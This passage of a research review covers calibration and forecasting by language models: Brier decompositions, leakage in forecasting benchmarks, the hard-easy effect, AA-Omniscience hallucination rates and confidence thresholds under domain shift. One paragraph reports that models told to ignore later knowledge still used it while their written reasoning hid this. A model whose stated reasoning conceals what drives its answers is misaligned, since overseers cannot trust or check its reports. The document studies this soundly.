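Nel reports much larger calibration errors, such as an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration. These errors are probably inflated, because the prompt asked for the probability of "yes" but most of the models often seem to have given their confidence in their own answer. GPT-5.2's scores imply that it answered "no" about 230 times, yet it gave a probability below 0.5 only once. If it was 95% sure of "no" and wrote 95, the scoring would have treated this as a 95% probability of "yes". Comparing average confidence with accuracy avoids this problem and still shows overconfidence in every model.

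Newer models are only slightly better than chance when they rely on memory alone. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. They convert the Brier score into an index:

$$\text{Brier Index}=100\,\bigl(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier}}\bigr)$$

Always answering 0.5 gives an index of 50. The best model without search reached 55.0, which corresponds to a Brier score of 0.20. Search raised every model's index, by 3.4 points on average, and the leading group reached 57 to 58. On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, the best models matched the market. On about a quarter of all questions, the models did worse on average than if they had always answered 0.5, with or without search.

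How much the models gained from search depended mostly on how much they read. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question, and search raised its accuracy by only 2.4 points.

Systems built for forecasting do better. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters by July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for evidence and combines forecasts from several models. In Metaculus's tournament, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the lead was only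 0.26 points per question, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes as far from statistically significant.

Good scores on ForecastBench's market questions don't necessarily reflect a model's own judgement, because some systems see the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its point is supported by an independent analysis, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), which found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten the price. A system that copies a well-calibrated price will also look well calibrated, but this is little evidence of how it would do on a question without a market.

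Calibration still varies between models that forecast about equally well. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. Training can improve calibration. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), reinforcement learning on about 2,100 forecasting questions lowered the expected calibration error of a small Qwen3.5 model from 0.185 to 0.128, below that of Claude Opus 4.5 and the other large models tested.

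### Leaked answers and changing questions

If a model has access to the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict, it will look well informed and well calibrated, and the results won't show the effect of the cutoff. Easier questions after the cutoff also hide the effect, as may have happened on Polymarket, and harder ones can produce results that look like it.

Answers can leak through training data later than the stated cutoff, through search results, or through the choice of questions. If a test from 2026 includes only questions that have already resolved, the answer to "Will this happen before 2030?" is almost certainly yes.

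Search engines' date filters don't prevent later information from leaking into results, since an old page may have been updated. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked more than 70,000 pages that Google and DuckDuckGo returned for about 390 resolved questions. Leaks were common, and models given the leaked pages reached a Brier score of 0.10, far better than they did without them. Wang and colleagues therefore combined an archive of pages saved before the forecast date with live search results that another model had screened. The screening model was given neither the question nor its answer, and it withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages.

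Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not fully stop it from using that knowledge. When Li, Wang and colleagues instructed their models to use only knowledge from before 2023, the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between earlier and later questions. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so reading it would not have shown that the models were using them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) estimates how much a model remembers about a company's results in a given period. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the experimenter adds the probabilities of "up" and "down". If forecasts are better where this sum is high, memory is probably helping.

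Live tests such as ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and FutureX avoid leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but models tested at different times face different questions. The superforecasters on ForecastBench last made predictions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* notes that they and the latest models have answered none of the same questions. The claim that AI has matched them therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute says becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

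## Comparing calibration between domains of different difficulty

Calibration scores depend on question difficulty. New domains are often harder than the ones researchers tested a model on before, and expected calibration error (ECE) tends to rise when accuracy falls. ECE can rise even if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. A higher ECE in an unfamiliar subject is therefore weak evidence that the model's confidence is a worse guide to which of its answers are right.

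### Two examples with constant confidence

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.75. Its ECE is 0.05 in a domain where 80% of its answers are right and 0.45 in a domain where 30% are right. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both domains, because a constant confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The ECE is low in the first domain only because 0.75 happens to be close to the accuracy there.

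The higher ECE doesn't show that the model has changed, but it matters to anyone who relies on the model's stated confidence, because a stated 75% is far more misleading in the second domain.

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, found that the average stated confidence of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 99.9% on both ARC's school science questions and TriviaQA. Its accuracy was 92% on ARC and 60% on TriviaQA, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08 on ARC and 0.40 on TriviaQA.

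Pooling domains can instead hide calibration errors, as with the history and tax law questions described earlier. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 might be right 80% of the time in one domain and 40% of the time in another of equal size. Its pooled ECE would then be zero, even though its confidence would be off by 0.20 in each domain.

If every calculation uses the same confidence groups, a pooled ECE can't be higher than the weighted average of the separate ECEs, but it can be much lower. In a mild case from Ghosh and Panday, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a pooled ECE of 0.122 over four datasets, while its four separate ECEs averaged about 0.16. The model was underconfident on HellaSWAG and overconfident on the other three datasets.

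### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into three parts. Sort the $n$ answers into groups that share the same confidence $c_k$. Let $n_k$ be the size of a group, $a_k$ its accuracy and $a$ the accuracy over all answers. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

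Reliability measures miscalibration, so low values are good despite its name. Resolution is high when groups of answers with different confidence also differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy and is largest when half the answers are right.

A related measure, the skill score, compares the model with a constant prediction of the domain's accuracy, which has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$:

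$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier}}{a(1-a)}=\frac{\text{resolution}-\text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

A perfect model has a skill of 1, the constant prediction has a skill of 0, and any model worse than the constant prediction has a negative skill. The table shows both measures for the examples above. The last row adds a model that distinguishes the two pooled domains and states 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other.

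| Confidence and accuracy | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 where accuracy is 0.80 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1625 | −0.02 |
| 0.75 where accuracy is 0.30 | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.4125 | −0.96 |
| 0.60 throughout, two domains pooled | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.80 and 0.40, two domains pooled | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The Brier score rises by 0.25 from the first row to the second. Miscalibration accounts for 0.20 of this and the change in uncertainty for 0.05. Resolution, which measures how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones, is zero in both rows and contributes nothing.

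The split is exact only if every answer in a group has the same confidence, so grouping similar values leaves a small remainder. When groups contain few answers, chance differences in their accuracy inflate both reliability and resolution. Resolution also can't exceed uncertainty, which makes its raw values hard to compare between domains. A resolution of 0.04 is close to the maximum where accuracy is 0.05, but modest where accuracy is 0.5.

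Dividing by uncertainty solves that last problem but makes the skill score very sensitive when accuracy is near 0 or 1. The smaller model trained with CALIBER, for example, had a skill of about 0.26 on TriviaQA and −2.4 on SimpleQA, where it was right only 5% of the time. The skill score also compares the model with a prediction that uses the domain's accuracy, which nobody knows in advance for a new domain. A negative score there may only mean that the model had no information about how hard the domain was.

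### AUROC, the ceiling on overconfidence and matched questions

AUROC compares the model's confidence in right answers with its confidence in wrong ones, so a change in accuracy alone doesn't alter it. It can show whether a rise in ECE comes with a loss of discrimination. For example, GPT-5.4's ECE was much higher on the local Marathi questions than on English trivia, but its AUROC was only slightly lower.

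AUROC has to be computed within each domain. In the last row of the table above, the model's confidence is constant within each domain, so its AUROC there is 0.5, but the pooled AUROC is 0.71. Even within one domain, a high AUROC may only reflect a mixture of easy and hard questions, as in the simulation by Xia and colleagues. AUROC is also imprecise when a model gets few questions right, as on SimpleQA.

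Average confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.10, and one that is right 30% of the time by at most 0.70. Dividing overconfidence by this maximum allows a fairer comparison between domains. For example, overconfidence of 0.05 in the first case and 0.35 in the second are both half the maximum. If the model is fully confident in all its right answers, this ratio equals its average confidence in its wrong ones. The ratio isn't useful for underconfident models, and it becomes unstable when accuracy is close to 1.

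A more direct remedy is to compare questions of equal difficulty. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.65 on questions from familiar subjects that it gets right in 40% of attempts. If its average confidence is 0.80 on questions from a new subject with the same success rate, difficulty doesn't explain the extra 0.15. The experimenter should use one set of attempts to match the questions and another to score them. Otherwise, some questions will look easy or hard only because of luck in the matching attempts.

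Matching is harder when the measure of difficulty comes from another source. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual methods: having people rate the questions, having a language model rate them, or varying how much context the question gives. Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for models and vice versa, models' ratings have their own biases, and extra context may not change difficulty by a predictable amount. Matching can also leave few questions to compare if nearly everything in the new subject is harder than anything in the old one.

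### The hard-easy effect

People's confidence also responds too little to difficulty. In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were more overconfident on harder questions and became underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it stays closer to its average than accuracy does. Accuracy therefore falls more than confidence when questions get harder and rises more when they get easier.

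This can happen even to a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose that half of the questions are easy, with an accuracy of 0.9, and half are hard, with an accuracy of 0.5. The model can only guess which kind each question is, and it guesses correctly 75% of the time. Among the questions that look easy, accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.8. Among those that look hard, accuracy is 0.6. If the model states confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 for these two groups, it is perfectly calibrated.

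The same answers can also be sorted by the real difficulty of the questions. On the easy questions, the model states 0.8 in three cases out of four and 0.6 in the fourth, for an average of 0.75, so it is underconfident by 0.15. On the hard questions, its average is 0.65, so it is overconfident by 0.15. The model used the information it had correctly. The hard-easy effect appeared because the experimenter sorted the questions by their real difficulty, which the model couldn't fully detect.

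A researcher who picks an unfamiliar domain where the model does badly is sorting by difficulty in the same way, and can expect some overconfidence as a result. But noise alone can't explain overconfidence across the full range of questions, since in the example the errors on easy and hard questions cancel exactly.

### Eleven models on easy and hard tests

Michael and colleagues tested for the same effect in eleven language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, using six sets of questions. For most sets, the models reasoned briefly, answered, and stated a probability for their answer or for each option. The researchers published their analysis plan beforehand, but compared the sets by difficulty only after seeing the results.

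On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. If every question counts equally, the results for the separate sets imply lower averages, about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still 9 points. The table shows averages over the eleven models for five of the sets.

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 0.96 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
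| SAT (reading comprehension) | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| LSAT (logic puzzles) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| HaluEval (judging given answers) | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The overall gap depends on this mixture. A study that used only SciQ and the SAT would have concluded that language models are underconfident. The 100% ceiling on confidence may contribute to this, because a model that is right 96% of the time can be overconfident by at most 4 points but underconfident by much more.

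HaluEval is a different kind of task, in which the models rated answers supplied by Michael and colleagues instead of writing their own. About half of these answers were false, and the prompt presented each one as the model's own. This may have added to the overconfidence, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer more highly when it appears to be theirs.

The LSAT results come closest to separating difficulty from content, because the same puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models got at least 95% of them right, with an average confidence of 0.94. The other seven got 29% to 45% right, with an average confidence of 0.78. Accuracy differed by 59 points between the two groups, but confidence differed by only 16. The comparison covers 86 of the 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only those for which every model gave a usable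 response.

### LifeEval

The tests in that table differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore created LifeEval, which varies the difficulty but keeps the task the same. Each prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model predicts the age at which the person will die and states the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

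Official life tables give the right value for that probability. If the model guesses age $k$ and the allowed error is $r$ years, the chance of success is

$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that age and sex dies before the next birthday. The best possible guess gives the highest $p$ for each question, and difficulty is 1 minus that value. The scores contain no luck, because Michael and colleagues compare confidence with a known probability instead of a single person's death.

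When the guess had to be within 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their real chance of success was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and their real chance of success was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest, with confidence rising by only 46 points while the chance of success rose by 82.

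Reasoning models did much better than the others:

| Average of | Success | Confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.037 | 1.7 points |
| Six chat models | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.150 | 7.3 points |

The two groups were almost equally accurate, so higher accuracy can't explain the reasoning models' better calibration. The confidence of Haiku 3, the oldest Claude model tested, barely changed with difficulty. Its overconfidence rose by 10.0 points for every 10-point increase in difficulty, as it would if its confidence were constant.

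Some of the reasoning models may have remembered the life tables, which are public. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, Michael and colleagues found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from OpenAI's o3. They found almost none in the responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, yet its overconfidence rose by only 1.8 points per 10 points of difficulty. The hard-easy effect also remained when they removed every response with any sign of remembered values. So memory can't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage, though only a few dozen responses from R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were left after this removal.

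LifeEval covers a familiar subject, since training data includes plenty about how long people live. Models can therefore be overconfident on hard questions without any domain shift. The difficulty is also easy to see, because 1 year is a narrower target than 20. Models that adjust their confidence too little here may well adjust it even less when the sign of difficulty is an obscure name in an ordinary-looking question, but LifeEval doesn't test this.

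*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found the same pattern in a different set of tasks. It compared twelve models on a standard and a hard subset. All twelve were more overconfident on the hard one, and average overconfidence rose from 0.20 to 0.42.

### Does the Dunning-Kruger effect apply to models?

Ghosh and Panday argue that language models show something like the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill tend to overestimate it. They asked four models 1,500 questions from each of four datasets and found that the least accurate model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, was by far the most overconfident.

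The table tests whether this requires any difference in self-knowledge. The fifth column shows what overconfidence would have been if every model had stated 95% confidence on every question. The last column is the actual overconfidence divided by its maximum possible value, which is 1 minus accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence | At a constant 95% | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
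| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.809 | 0.995 | 0.186 | 0.141 | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.754 | 0.860 | 0.106 | 0.196 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.709 | 0.979 | 0.270 | 0.241 | 0.93 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.233 | 0.957 | 0.724 | 0.717 | 0.94 |

Assuming constant confidence reproduces Kimi K2's result almost exactly. Average confidence varied by 14 points between the models and accuracy by 58, so subtracting accuracy from confidence is enough to make the least accurate model look the most overconfident. When overconfidence is measured as a share of its maximum possible value, the most accurate model was also the most overconfident. That model's confidence had almost no correlation with whether it was right (0.01), compared with 0.10 for Kimi K2.

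The claim therefore holds only in the narrow sense that the weakest model overestimated its accuracy by the most points. This result gives no reason to think that weaker models are worse at recognizing their errors. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made a related objection to the human version in 2002, arguing that regression to the mean explains part of it. The remaining difference in these data is that Claude Haiku 4.5 stated lower confidence than the other three models, which has little to do with its accuracy.

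Even the basic figures in Ghosh and Panday's paper need caution. Kimi K2 got only 6.6% right on HellaSWAG, where guessing among the four endings would give 25%, which suggests a problem with the format or marking of its answers. The standard deviation of 41.0 reported for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence is impossible, because numbers between 0 and 100 with an average of 86 can have a standard deviation of at most 34.7. The paper treats this wide spread as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence to difficulty, so that conclusion is unreliable.

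### No link in BIG-Bench

The hard-easy effect does not always appear. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues plotted ECE against accuracy for every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models. The tasks have different numbers of options, so the researchers rescaled accuracy to make guessing count as 0 and a perfect score as 1. They found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration.

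The models' confidence must have fallen on many of the tasks where accuracy was low, because constant high confidence would have given harder tasks a much higher ECE. This fits the evidence that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly, since Kadavath and colleagues used base models and read confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. Michael and colleagues tested post-trained models and mostly used stated confidence. Either difference could explain why the two studies' results disagree.

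The BIG-Bench comparison can't fully rule out a hard-easy effect, however, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Underconfidence on easy tasks and overconfidence on hard ones could both raise ECE, leaving no overall correlation between ECE and accuracy. Plotting overconfidence against accuracy would show whether the effect is there.

### Differences by subject in AA-Omniscience

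*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) compares models on professional subjects instead of trivia. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for leading models. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

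The test records whether a model answers or abstains, not a numeric confidence. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers and $a$ abstentions, the two main scores are

$$\text{index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}\qquad\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it did not get right. It can differ greatly from the share of all questions answered wrongly and from the share of given answers that are wrong. The table shows all three for models from the first round, ignoring partially correct answers.

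| Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the three, but it abstains on most questions. When it does answer, it is often wrong, and slightly more often than GPT-5.

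The hallucination rate is overconfidence divided by its maximum possible value, if answering counts as a confidence of 1 and abstaining or answering partially counts as 0. Overconfidence is then the share of questions answered wrongly, and its maximum is the share not answered correctly. The rate therefore adjusts for differences in accuracy, but a model can get a perfect rate by never answering. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B at one point had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%. Its name suggests that it has only about a billion parameters.

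The index, by contrast, can improve even if a model gets no better at judging when to answer. When Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13 points, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points above the previous best. Those figures imply that it still answered incorrectly, rather than declining to answer, on roughly 85% of the questions it didn't get right.

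In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public and added new ones, so later scores are not comparable with the first round. The current version has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54 points and has a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and abstains on most of the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 is more accurate, at 68%, but has a lower index of 46.

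OpenAI's newest models guess far more often. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate than Astra, so a model's accuracy is evidently separate from its ability to recognise gaps in its knowledge.

The best model also varies by subject. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in their own field.

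These rankings don't show whether a model's confidence is less reliable in one subject than in another, because they use the index, which also rises with accuracy. A model that answered every question would score 20 in a subject where it was right 60% of the time and −40 in one where it was right 30% of the time, even though its hallucination rate would be 100% in both.

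## Choosing which questions to answer when domains are mixed

A system can show only the answers a model gives with high confidence and pass the other questions to a person, a stronger model or a search engine. This works well when all the questions come from one familiar subject. But when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed, answers with the same confidence can differ greatly in accuracy, so a confidence threshold that was safe for familiar questions may let through too many errors on unfamiliar ones.

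### Thresholds, coverage and risk

The simplest rule is to answer question $i$ if the system's confidence $c_i$ is at least a threshold $\gamma$, and to abstain otherwise. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when risking an error is worse than not answering.

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. With $y_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

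$$\text{coverage}(\gamma)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\gamma]\qquad\text{risk}(\gamma)=\frac{\sum_i\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\gamma]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\gamma]}$$

Suppose ten answers, from the most to the least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. A threshold that keeps the top three gives a coverage of 0.3 and a risk of 0. One that keeps the top six gives a coverage of 0.6 and a risk of 0.17, and answering everything gives a risk of 0.4. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold, and a lower curve is better.

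The curve depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so halving every confidence value would leave it unchanged. A model that has learned to decide for itself when to abstain gives a single point instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares such a model with a threshold rule at the same coverage.

### One threshold for two domains

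Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, were the first to study this problem for natural-language questions. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a dataset of questions answered from Wikipedia passages. They then tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from one of five datasets it had not seen. The five were NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with passages from news articles, web pages and Wikipedia. BERT got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18% to 48% on each of the other datasets.

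The obvious confidence signal is the probability BERT assigns to its chosen answer. As an alternative, Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator to predict whether BERT is right. The calibrator is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its seven inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities.

Developers rarely have examples from the exact domain their users will ask about, but they may have some from another domain. The calibrator was therefore trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one "known" new dataset, and the test used a different, "unknown" one. The table averages the results over all 20 ways of choosing the known and unknown datasets.

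| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top probability, BERT also trained on the known dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row follows from BERT's overall accuracy of about 60%. With a perfect ranking, BERT would answer all the questions it gets right, then add ones it gets wrong until accuracy fell to 80%. Coverage would then be 0.60/0.80, or about 75%.

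Top probability did poorly because the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. At a confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the new datasets. If 100 new-dataset questions fall just above a threshold of 0.6 and 100 SQuAD questions fall just below it, the system answers the new-dataset questions and gets about 45 right. It skips the SQuAD questions, although it would have got about 80 of them right. Answering the SQuAD questions instead would leave coverage the same and avoid about 35 errors.

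Confidence can rank answers well within each domain but less well when domains are mixed. When Kamath and colleagues tested on SQuAD alone or on a new dataset alone, top probability did about as well as the calibrator. The calibrator did better only when they mixed the two. No single threshold on top probability works for both datasets, because the threshold that suits SQuAD is too low for the new one.

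The calibrator's gain came almost entirely from SQuAD. At 80% accuracy, the reported figures imply that the model answered roughly 59% of the SQuAD questions and 37% of the others when top probability decided which to answer, compared with 76% and 36% when the calibrator decided. The 80% is also an average across users who would see very different accuracy. With top probability, 92% of answers to SQuAD questions were right, but only 58% of answers to the other questions were.

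Passage length was one of the calibrator's most useful inputs, and removing it lowered coverage at 80% accuracy to 51.7%. Passage length differs a lot between the datasets, so the calibrator may partly have learned which dataset each question came from. The calibrator helped most when the known and unknown datasets were similar, such as TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use text from web pages. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

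### Why refusing everything unfamiliar is too cautious

A system could instead detect unfamiliar questions and refuse them all. Kamath and colleagues tried this by training the same kind of random forest to tell SQuAD questions from others and using its output as confidence. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 37.9% of questions with this method, compared with 48.2% with top probability.

A perfect detector of out-of-domain questions would have done only slightly better. It would have answered all the SQuAD questions and no others, covering 50% of the questions at 81% accuracy. It would have rejected every correct answer on the new datasets, and it could not have reached 90% accuracy because it doesn't separate correct SQuAD answers from wrong ones.

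Unfamiliarity can be an even weaker guide with language models. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each question was from familiar ones in the internal activations of two Qwen3 models. This distance alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other. Some unfamiliar questions were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some questions that resembled familiar ones.

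Spotting questions that have no answer, such as those about invented things, is a different task. When Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on a version of SQuAD that included unanswerable questions, the calibrator was hardly any better at choosing which questions to answer in the mixed-domain test.

### Thresholds for large language models

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, ran a similar test on a current type of model, Gemma 2 2B. They trained a linear probe on its hidden states to predict whether the model's answer was right. About 99% of the training questions came from SQuAD and the rest from TruthfulQA. They applied the probe to six other sets of questions about passages, including passages from biomedicine and school textbooks.

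| | Original datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy of answers with confidence above 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Coverage at 95% accuracy | 62.1% | 20.7% |

The ranking held up fairly well, but at the same threshold, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 12%. The system could answer only a third as many questions on the new datasets, and even that is a best case, because the threshold was chosen using the correct answers to those datasets. Part of this drop comes from the model's lower accuracy, which Alves and Vermeersch can't separate from the effect of poorer ranking.

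The other signals did far worse. Using average token probability, the model could answer only 0.3% of the new questions at 95% accuracy. The model's stated confidence had a low ECE of 0.07 on the original datasets, but no threshold on it gave even 90% accuracy there. Stated confidence took only eight different values across 10,705 answers, and most of these were close to the model's overall accuracy.

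How badly a threshold transfers depends on the signal. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, compared 19 signals. They set thresholds to catch a target share of the wrong answers, then measured the gap between that target and the share actually caught, averaged over all targets. The table shows this average gap for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, with thresholds fitted on three datasets.

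| Signal | Fitted on TriviaQA | Fitted on Natural Questions | Fitted on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Thresholds from GSM8K, the school mathematics set, were the worst for every signal in the table. Semantic entropy was among the most stable signals, and its gap for GPT-4o-mini never exceeded 0.06. Stated confidence missed its target by a wide margin for Llama even without a shift.

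Other evidence is mixed. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) chose thresholds on one set of long factual answers and found that risk stayed broadly near its target on another. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026), answers with at least 0.9 confidence were wrong 3.9% of the time on questions about biology, 7.5% on cybersecurity and 38.1% on scientific papers, though only 21 answers about papers reached that confidence.

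Training a model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt doesn't remove the problem. A model in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) answered 31% of TriviaQA questions and got 26% of those wrong. On the harder Natural Questions set, it answered only 12.5% and got 54% of those wrong, so it still answered far too often for the stated thresholds of 65% and 85%.

### Guarantees and the assumption behind them

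A developer may want a guarantee that the error rate stays below, say, 10%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a common procedure. The developer collects marked calibration questions and calculates an upper bound on the error rate for each possible threshold, allowing for bad luck in the sample. The system then uses the most permissive threshold whose bound is below the target.

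The bound explains why such guarantees need a fair amount of data. If the model answers $n$ calibration questions without a single error, the upper bound at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model answers all 25 questions in a sample correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is still 11.3%. Certifying an error rate below 10% at that confidence level takes at least 29 questions, all answered correctly.

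Conformal prediction gives a related guarantee about sets of answers. For each calibration question, the developer computes a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If the cutoff is 0.85, the system returns every option with a probability of at least 0.15 for each new question.

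This works because the new question's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 ranks among the old and new scores. At least 90% of the time, therefore, the score is at or below the cutoff and the set contains the right option. This guarantee holds however good or poor the model is, but a poor model returns larger sets.

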